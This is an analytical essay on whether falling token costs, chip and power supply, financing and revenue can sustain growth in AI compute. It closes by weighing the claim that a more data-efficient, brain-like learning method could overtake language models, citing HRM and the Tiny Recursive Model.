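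Several software techniques make tokens cheaper to generate. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. Sparse attention lets a model look back at only part of the earlier text. Engineers also compress the cache in which a model stores its work on earlier tokens, or move it to cheaper memory. Many models now use a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights for each token. Artificial Analysis guesses that software improvements of this kind have cut the compute per query to about a third since GPT-4.

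Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that better chips cut the cost of a given amount of computing performance by 30% a year, or a factor of 1.4. The gains for agents may be larger. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work.

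Prices also depend on profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, which keeps its price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared the open-weight trend with the overall one to see how much of the fall came from competition. Their estimates break down like this:

| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
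| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Competition and other pricing effects | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The first two rows almost exactly match the rates Ord assumed for o3. His average rate was reasonable, but o3's price was far from average. The decline in the third row is the least likely to last, because a company can give up its profit margin only once. Competition can still lower prices quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index, at about a third of the cost, a month after Fable 5 came out.

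### How expensive answers become training data

Distillation matters for Ord's argument because it turns an inference cost into a training cost. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 50 attempts, at $1 per attempt. Each correct answer costs $50, and 10,000 of them cost $500,000. If the developer trains the next model on those answers, and that model solves such problems for $1 each, the savings of $49 per problem cover the $500,000 after about 10,000 problems and continue after that. Ord objected to inference scaling because its cost can't be spread over more users, but the cost of this training data can.

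The cycle can then repeat. The new model will solve some harder problems once in 50 attempts, and those answers can train its successor. This works only if the old model succeeds at least occasionally and the developer can recognize a correct answer. The second condition also limits RL.

Companies rarely disclose how much they use this cycle. Olmo 3's developers did, and most of the model's ability to use long answers came from imitating other reasoning models. Alberto reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Artificial Analysis scored Luna 8 points below Sol and found that it cost about 80% less per task. OpenAI's statement means that an expensive model helped make a cheaper one, though it doesn't establish that Luna learned from Sol's answers.

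Imitation should make catching up faster than leading, and it seems to. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to match a given score on Artificial Analysis' index fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. Earlier work on pretraining alone had found a fall of about threefold a year. The post forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One commenter thought the method overstated progress because developers tune later models more to the benchmarks and have them use more reasoning, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

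### The wait between possible and affordable

If the cost of a task falls by a constant factor each year, its cost after *t* years is the first cost divided by that factor *t* times over. Setting this equal to the price a buyer will accept gives the length of the wait:

delay in years = log(first cost / acceptable cost) / log(yearly fall)

A task that AI first does at 10 times the human cost reaches parity after one year if costs fall tenfold a year, and after about 1.4 years if they fall fivefold. Other starting points give these delays, in years:

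| First cost, as a multiple of a person's | Costs fall 4 times a year | 5 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

Ord's forecast for o3 is the bottom figure under a fourfold fall. The problem with the forecast was that the formula treats the yearly fall as constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A first success often uses brute force, which leaves a lot of room to cut costs, while an old and easy capability may already run on a small, efficient model. A tenfold premium disappears in eight months at the 31-fold rate but takes more than four years to disappear at the 1.7-fold rate.

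In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark made of games, in a run that cost about $19,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses. If the run had covered all of the roughly 150 games planned for the benchmark, it would have cost about $125 a game, or ten times the human price. It used only part of the benchmark, so the real ratio is higher. By the formula, if costs fall tenfold a year, Astra's level of play should take at least a year to match the human price, and longer if costs fall more slowly.

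### What could slow the fall

Epoch AI expects that models below some size will be too small to work as capable general agents, however well their developers distill them, but nobody knows what that size is. Artificial Analysis finds that larger open-weight models consistently answer factual questions more accurately than smaller ones. A small model can reason at length about what it knows, but it has less room to store facts, and looking them up adds to the cost.

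Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, part of the measured fall in cost is an illusion. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* look like a good illustration:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
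| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The three smaller models come fairly close to GPT-6.2 on the oldest puzzles and fail almost completely on the newest, which are games. A buyer who judged them by ARC-AGI-1 would badly overestimate them. But GPT-5.6, OpenAI's leading model in July, also failed on the games, and GPT-6 nearly solved them two months later, so the smaller models may only be several months behind. If they are still failing in the spring of 2027, brittleness will be the better explanation.

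Total bills can rise while unit prices fall, because people use the savings to buy more. Artificial Analysis gives rough factors for the change since GPT-4. Smaller models have cut compute to about a tenth, and software and chips have each cut costs to about a third, which together make a query about 90 times cheaper. But the most capable models need about 5 times as much compute per query, reasoning uses about 10 times as many tokens, and an agent makes about 20 times as many requests. Those increases multiply to 1,000, so the net cost is about 11 times higher. This agrees with the company's remark that one deep research query can cost more than ten times as much as an original GPT-4 query. The larger bill doesn't mean that AI has become worse value, because the buyer gets a research report instead of a short answer.

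### Does this answer Ord?

The falling cost of a given capability answers a claim about how long a task stays expensive. Ord claimed instead that the best systems at each moment cost more and more compared with people, which can be true even as the cost of a given task falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a fixed score fell, the price of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if inference gets 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs 10 times as much as before. Only five to seven models set the records on each of their benchmarks, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

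The delay formula connects the two claims. If each new capability arrives at the same multiple of human cost, the delay stays constant and affordable AI improves as fast as the best AI, some months behind. If the multiple grows, the delay grows too:

| Yearly rise in the first cost, relative to a person's | Yearly fall afterwards | Speed of affordable AI, compared with the best AI |
|---|---|---|
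| none | 10 times | 100% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 68% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 50% |

Falling prices keep the gap from stopping progress altogether, but they don't cancel Ord's effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured something close to the last column by holding the cost of running a benchmark fixed. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast as they did without that limit. On maths and software, they improved more than 80% as fast. Ord's worry therefore fits the science questions much better than maths and software, where developers have concentrated their RL.

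The evidence on what a capability costs when it is first reached is mixed. On ARC-AGI-2, the highest score cost $1.93 per task in mid-2025, $15.72 in December, and $13.62 in early 2026, when Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol cost close to $20,000 to score 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra cost about the same to score 99.9%. For software agents, the reanalysis of METR's data found no upward trend in the cost of successful runs relative to human wages. This corresponds to the first row of the table.

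Some users don't wait for prices to fall. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the coding-agent usage of OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Running the newest models for these researchers takes up chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model, and lower prices next year won't free those chips now.

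## Can chips, power and money keep up with the growth in compute?

Cheaper tokens help a company only if it can get the chips to generate them, and in 2026 chips were scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, even though each new generation of chips gives more computing for the money. It identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause, because their compute was growing faster than the world's.

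### How many years the multiples would take

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, that figure grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The capacity to run agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

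Dividing the logarithm of a multiple by the logarithm of the yearly growth converts it into years. These are the waits for Ord's 10,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold increases in RL compute, and for a hundredfold one:

| Yearly growth | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (chips sold) | 5.0 years | 10.1 years | 15.1 years |
| 4.6 times (capacity to run agents) | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 9.1 years |
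| 7.5 times (chips sold, with an assumed threefold yearly gain in efficiency) | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

If compute grows 2.5 times a year, each further tenfold increase takes two and a half years, whereas OpenAI made the one between o1 and o3 in a few months.

The second row is a reasonable guide to inference, and partly to RL's practice attempts. But it comes from a single year, and chips may not improve as much for agents every year. The threefold gain in the last row is close to the gain Gundlach and colleagues found from better models and software on science and maths questions. Nobody outside the companies knows the gain for RL at the largest scale. If it is near threefold, the 10,000-fold increase takes less than five years, but the millionfold one takes about seven.

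The table also holds a developer's share of the world's chips constant, but the leading developers have been increasing their shares. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold growth each year. Even so, OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half.

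Epoch AI illustrated how long this room to grow might last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, they would have about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the October estimate suggests, they would need every AI chip in the world after about three and a half years. Even going from 20% to 100% is only a fivefold increase, which would shorten any wait in the table's first row by less than two years.

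A developer can also move compute between its own projects. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that training runs use about a tenth of a company's research compute and experiments use the rest. Putting all of that compute into one run would therefore give the run another tenfold increase, but this could happen only once and would stop the experiments that improve the next run.

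### Chips, power and places to put them

Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay about the limits of scaling, estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. AI chip makers could therefore keep expanding into spare capacity as long as packaging and memory kept up. After that, growth depends on building new factories, which another commenter expected to start limiting growth around 2028.

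Chip production has been able to grow quickly so far. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled, because the newer chips are also more powerful.

Power is a harder limit over the longer waits in the table. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, so each watt did about a third more computing every year. If that efficiency gain continues and total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, power use must grow almost 1.9-fold.

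If AI uses 30 gigawatts now, a hundredfold increase in compute over five years would raise that to about 700 gigawatts, more than the United States uses on average today. A 10,000-fold increase over ten years would raise it to about 16,000 gigawatts, between four and five times the world's present electricity use. The ten-year wait assumes that this growth continues, but limited power supply would almost certainly interrupt it first unless chips become much more efficient.

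Agent capacity can grow faster than power use because newer chips run agents more efficiently. At the recent rate, capacity would grow a hundredfold in about three years and require seven or eight times the power. Artificial Analysis now tests hardware by how many coding agents it can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed, because power increasingly limits how much AI companies can run.

Developers also need data centres to house the chips. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power, a little slower than before. Installing the chips is quick by comparison. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, took about three months to install them after delivery in early 2025 and only weeks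 by the end of that year.

The slow part is getting land with a large grid connection, permits and a builder. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack dealt with this by working with several developers on five sites at once, for a total of 1.43 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Developers can also lose sites because of local politics. American voters opposed data centres in local ballots in November 2026, and a developer who loses such a vote has to find another site with power.

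These obstacles had not yet slowed the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than chip sales have grown.

### Who pays

Most of the money comes from a few large technology companies. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have yet to start, some of them lasting 30 years, and some of the rest is unrelated to data centres. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much the companies will spend in any one year.

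Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. In June Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to fund further growth in spending from savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

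Keeping compute growing at its recent pace would soon take far more money. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if that spending more than doubles every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, it still does not expect progress to stop, because constant spending adds chips every year and developers can train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

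Anthropic's share-sale filing of November 2026 gives the clearest view of a developer's finances. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than long-term capacity. It also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of the cost of AI.

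Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments outside that total. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so most of the money must come from future growth or from investors.

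OpenAI took the bigger gamble earlier. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In February its revenue was running at just over $25 billion a year, about half its planned compute spending. Revenue has grown since, but OpenAI still loses money. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of companies that "pull the risk dial too far". In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim took him to mean OpenAI and argued that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. The expensive short-term contracts in Anthropic's filing suggest that taekim had a point. A developer that orders too few chips has to buy more later at a higher price, while one that orders too many has to pay for them even if customers don't come.

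Lenders have been willing to share that risk. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a set of Anthropic projects announced when the company's revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, covers most of the lenders' possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. The main group of protected lenders receives 5.75% interest. Those who lent the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last, so they receive 8.5%.

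Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, especially as investors agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue took off, but the evidence is weaker for later years. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, and at the price of the first deal, the chips for 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion. The guarantees also come from suppliers that depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell, Broadcom would sell fewer chips just as lenders called on it to pay.

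### Whether revenue keeps up with the bill

Developers argue that more compute gives better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute. On this view, spending can grow exponentially as long as revenue grows as fast. A model that can finish a whole project may be worth more than the hours it saves, because the customer no longer needs to break up the work and supervise each piece. If its work were worth only the hourly wage of the people it replaces, a task twice as long would be worth twice as much, and a developer could not afford to spend four times as much to achieve it.

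Anthropic's figures for 2026 mostly support the developers. Revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. Here is the comparison by quarter, with first-quarter revenue worked out from the reported growth rate:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
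| First | $4.8 billion | about $3 billion | 63% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $6 billion | 52% |
| Third | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | 59% |

The first two compute figures come from press reports in May, before the second quarter had ended, so the small changes mean little. Over these nine months the compute bill tripled and its share of revenue stayed about the same.

Sceptics point to what companies have already promised to spend. Gartner, a research firm, has warned that much of the industry's investment may never pay off. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the two quarters. When prices fall, a developer has to sell many more tokens to cover the spending it has committed to.

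If Anthropic's revenue grew 47% a quarter, it would still grow 4.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the company's compute spending. But if revenue growth fell to 25% a quarter (2.4-fold a year) while compute spending kept quadrupling each year, compute would cost more than the company's entire revenue after a little over a year. To keep compute at 59% of revenue, Anthropic would have to slow the growth of its compute spending to 2.4-fold a year too, and the next tenfold increase in spending would take 2.6 years instead of 1.7.

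Companies show little sign yet of running out of uses for the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. This counters the claim that data centres will stand empty, though some of the demand comes from developers' own research and from customers who may use less if prices rise.

### If spending stops growing

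*Slowdown After 2028* compares the systems that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those OpenAI was building for 2026 and finds that computing power rose about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Only about 1.4-fold a year came from chips that gave more compute per dollar, and the rest came from higher spending. If this trend continued, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the essay considers impossible without a transformative commercial success. Once the budget for a training system stops growing, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

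A commenter who worked from chip production instead of budgets estimated growth of about 1.56-fold a year, which shortens the 22 years to 17. Ord's multiples would take a long time to reach at either rate. At 1.4-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 14 years and a 10,000-fold increase takes 27. Spending has exceeded what seemed plausible in early 2025, though. Anthropic's commitments alone are now more than $770 billion, although they cover all its computing over many years, not one training system.

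Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates. If those facts hold, the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth in compute:

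future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means doublings per year, so if a company's compute slows from two doublings a year to one, its models' time horizon also doubles half as often. Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach one month seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

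They tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while the compute varies. On a log-log plot, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays would be much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

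The most important assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit progress in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out AI speeding up its own development through better software alone. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make a much larger difference because a company can copy them. Kwa and colleagues also expected compute limits to slow the horizon's growth somewhat. They thought AI would automate a good deal of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and the best models of 2026 have probably reached that length.

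The rule already fits recent data badly. Before 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, but by early 2026 the horizon was doubling about 3.4 times a year and compute about twice. If the difference comes from RL's growth from a low base, it should fade and the rule should hold again. But AI help with research might make the rule obsolete.

Slower growth in compute would also take time to affect progress. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth falls sharply by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use the chips they have and can keep improving algorithms on them. If progress slows in 2027, as Ord expects, the cause would more likely be poor returns on compute than a shortage of it.

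## Would rising costs let a more efficient, brain-like method overtake?

A shortage of compute would hardly affect a method that learned as efficiently as a person does. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks such a method is possible but undiscovered. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs roughly the same learning algorithm everywhere, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. He expects someone to write it as a computer program eventually. The result would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can work out how to do almost any job a person can, and it would need far less compute than language models.

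Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of that one design invented farming, science and rockets. A person can take up industrial design without a redesigned brain, and Byrnes expects one AI design to work for every job in the same way.

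Byrnes guesses that an AI with a person's abilities and speed would need about one gaming GPU, both to run and to train from scratch. That would be a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. He doesn't defend these figures in the post, and says they come largely from his opinions about which computations the brain performs. He says the new method will probably arrive 5 to 25 years from 2025. He thinks going from the first impressive system to one far beyond human ability would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He considers this kind of AI very dangerous and hopes the people looking for it keep failing until someone knows how to make it safe.

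Byrnes's argument barely depends on the price of running language models. He believes that they will never become AGI, however much compute they get, so he would expect a rival method to overtake them even if chips were free. Rising costs would help the rival by giving it more time.

### What language models may be unable to learn

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitating text that people wrote. Imitation teaches a model a lot quickly, but he thinks it is naturally limited to what people already know. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) compares language models with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and in 72 hours surpassed what players had worked out over centuries. In his view, RL on language models only adjusts knowledge that came from people. One commenter replied that Go is a poor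 guide to other fields because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play as many games as needed, which isn't true of running a company.

Byrnes's most specific claim is about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, as people do in a new job. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines a language model that is trained on text containing no linear algebra and then given several textbooks on the subject to read. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

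His reason is that the model's weights no longer change. Each time it produces a token, it has to make sense of the textbooks from scratch in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another, as eigenvectors do on matrix multiplication, so he thinks the pass would run out of layers first. Notes wouldn't help, because they would be more text that the model couldn't understand. A student might need months with the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so pages that made no sense in the first week would become clear.

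Another participant thought that notes could help after all, because a model can work out an idea in its late layers, write it down as a simple explanation, and use that explanation in its early layers on the next pass. RL could teach it to write explanations that suit it. The participant agreed that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as new as linear algebra once was.

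Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. It would be informative, because most benchmarks test subjects that appear in the training text. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a little closer to that experiment, since a model has to work out their rules, and GPT-6 Astra nearly solved them. This result counts somewhat against Byrnes, although understanding the rules of a small game takes far fewer steps than understanding a branch of mathematics. He also admits that he finds it tricky to turn his view into concrete predictions about what future language models will fail to do, which makes it hard to disprove.

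### The compute in a human lifetime

The best-known estimate of the brain's computing power comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One method adds up the compute needed to imitate the signals between neurons and the changes that learning makes, and gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to do tasks as well as a person, given the right software.

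Thirty years is about a billion (10^9) seconds, so a person who learns for 30 years uses 10^24 operations at Carlsmith's central figure. Ord puts pretraining for a model of o3's generation at roughly 10^25, ten times as much. For more recent models, 10^26 is a reasonable round number. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less, but the largest runs probably took more, since 100,000 H100 chips at full speed do 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

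| Brain's operations a second | Total over 30 years | GPT-4's training (2 × 10^25), as a multiple | A run of 10^26, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 100 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 1 |

So the brain's advantage over a current training run could be anywhere from nothing to 10,000-fold. Byrnes's guess implies about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of GPT-4's training. Spread over 30 years, that is 2 × 10^13 operations a second, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. His claim is therefore right only if the brain takes unusually little computation to imitate, or if the new algorithm can learn from much less experience than a person gets.

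The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any child started learning. Byrnes answers that little of that work can fit in the genome. But people do much worse at new games when researchers remove the cues that let them use ordinary knowledge of the world, so part of their efficiency comes from what they already know. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to find the algorithm. A search with a thousand full-length trial runs of 10^24 operations each would use 10^27 operations, more than most single training runs today.

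An algorithm that suits neurons might also run on a GPU at a small fraction of the chip's rated speed, because a brain stores information and computes in the same place, while a GPU spends much of its time moving data between memory and processor. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) expects whatever is missing for human-like learning to need more compute.

Even if Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations a second is right, a brain-like AI might not be much cheaper to run than today's agents. A commenter on Byrnes's post calculated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, an hour at 10^15 operations a second costs about $2.40. The leading agents of early 2026, at 3% of human cost, did an hour of work by Ord's $120-an-hour engineer for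 $3.60. That difference is small for work that agents can already do, so to overtake them a brain-like AI would have to do things they can't, or be as efficient as Byrnes guesses, in which case an hour would cost about five cents.

### Laboratories looking for data-efficient learning

By late 2025, some well-known researchers agreed with Byrnes that something important was missing, though not necessarily about what it was. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run Safe Superintelligence, described the field as returning to an "age of research" after years of scaling. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he also agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that continual learning is important. Flapping Airplanes, a newer lab, set out to train capable models on far less data.

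People at Anthropic were less worried about continual learning. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., July 2026) observed that the field still largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing context, or choosing what text the model sees while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes thinks that approach can't work for really new ideas. Other researchers are trying to change the weights. A commenter in Byrnes's discussion pointed to Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the language model's weights. Byrnes replied that this wasn't what he meant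 by "real" continual learning. But Doc-to-LoRA is an attempt to add the missing ability to a language model instead of replacing the model.

### What small brain-inspired models have shown

The best-known result for a brain-inspired system came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a model (HRM) with only 27 million weights that learned from about 1,000 examples, without pretraining on text. It scored 40.3% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting and 21.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limited thinking budget. It also solved very hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes almost perfectly, while the reasoning models scored 0%.

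Wang and colleagues took three ideas from the brain. It processes information in a hierarchy of areas, the higher areas work more slowly than the lower ones, and signals loop back repeatedly. HRM likewise has a slow module that plans and a fast module that works out details. The fast module takes several steps to settle on an answer to its part of the problem. The slow module then updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point, so the model can compute for a long time without getting stuck. HRM never writes out its reasoning as text.

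The usual way to train such a looping network is to store every step and trace the errors back through all of them, so memory use grows with the number of steps. HRM traces errors only through the last step of each module, so its memory use stays constant. Wang and colleagues consider this more biologically plausible, but acknowledge that their modules don't correspond directly to the brain's rhythms.

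ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports what happened when the organization that runs the puzzles tested HRM on a hidden set. It scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize team called the first result impressive for such a small model and did not count the second as meaningful progress. The team then changed one part of the system at a time:

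| Change to HRM or its training | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | about 5 points lower |
| The model refines its answer once, instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes at the answer instead of one | the score doubles |
| Training uses only the example pairs from the 400 tasks in the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | within 4% of the best result |

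HRM's hierarchy, the part most clearly modelled on the brain, contributed little. Even HRM's 5-point advantage over the transformer may come from using more compute. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back to it to improve, and the loop mattered most during training. ARC Prize notes that an older design, the Universal Transformer, already had such a loop.

HRM's learning is also less like a person's than the headline suggests. It trained on 960 tasks, with up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of each. When it answers, it relies on a label for the puzzle, whose meaning it learned in training, and isn't given the puzzle's other examples. It therefore needs another training run before it can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle, which a person can look at and solve.

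A simpler, less brain-like model soon did better than HRM. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It replaces HRM's two modules with one small network that repeatedly updates a set of internal notes and then its answer, for up to 16 rounds. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) concludes that one network applied repeatedly can match or beat more complicated hierarchies.

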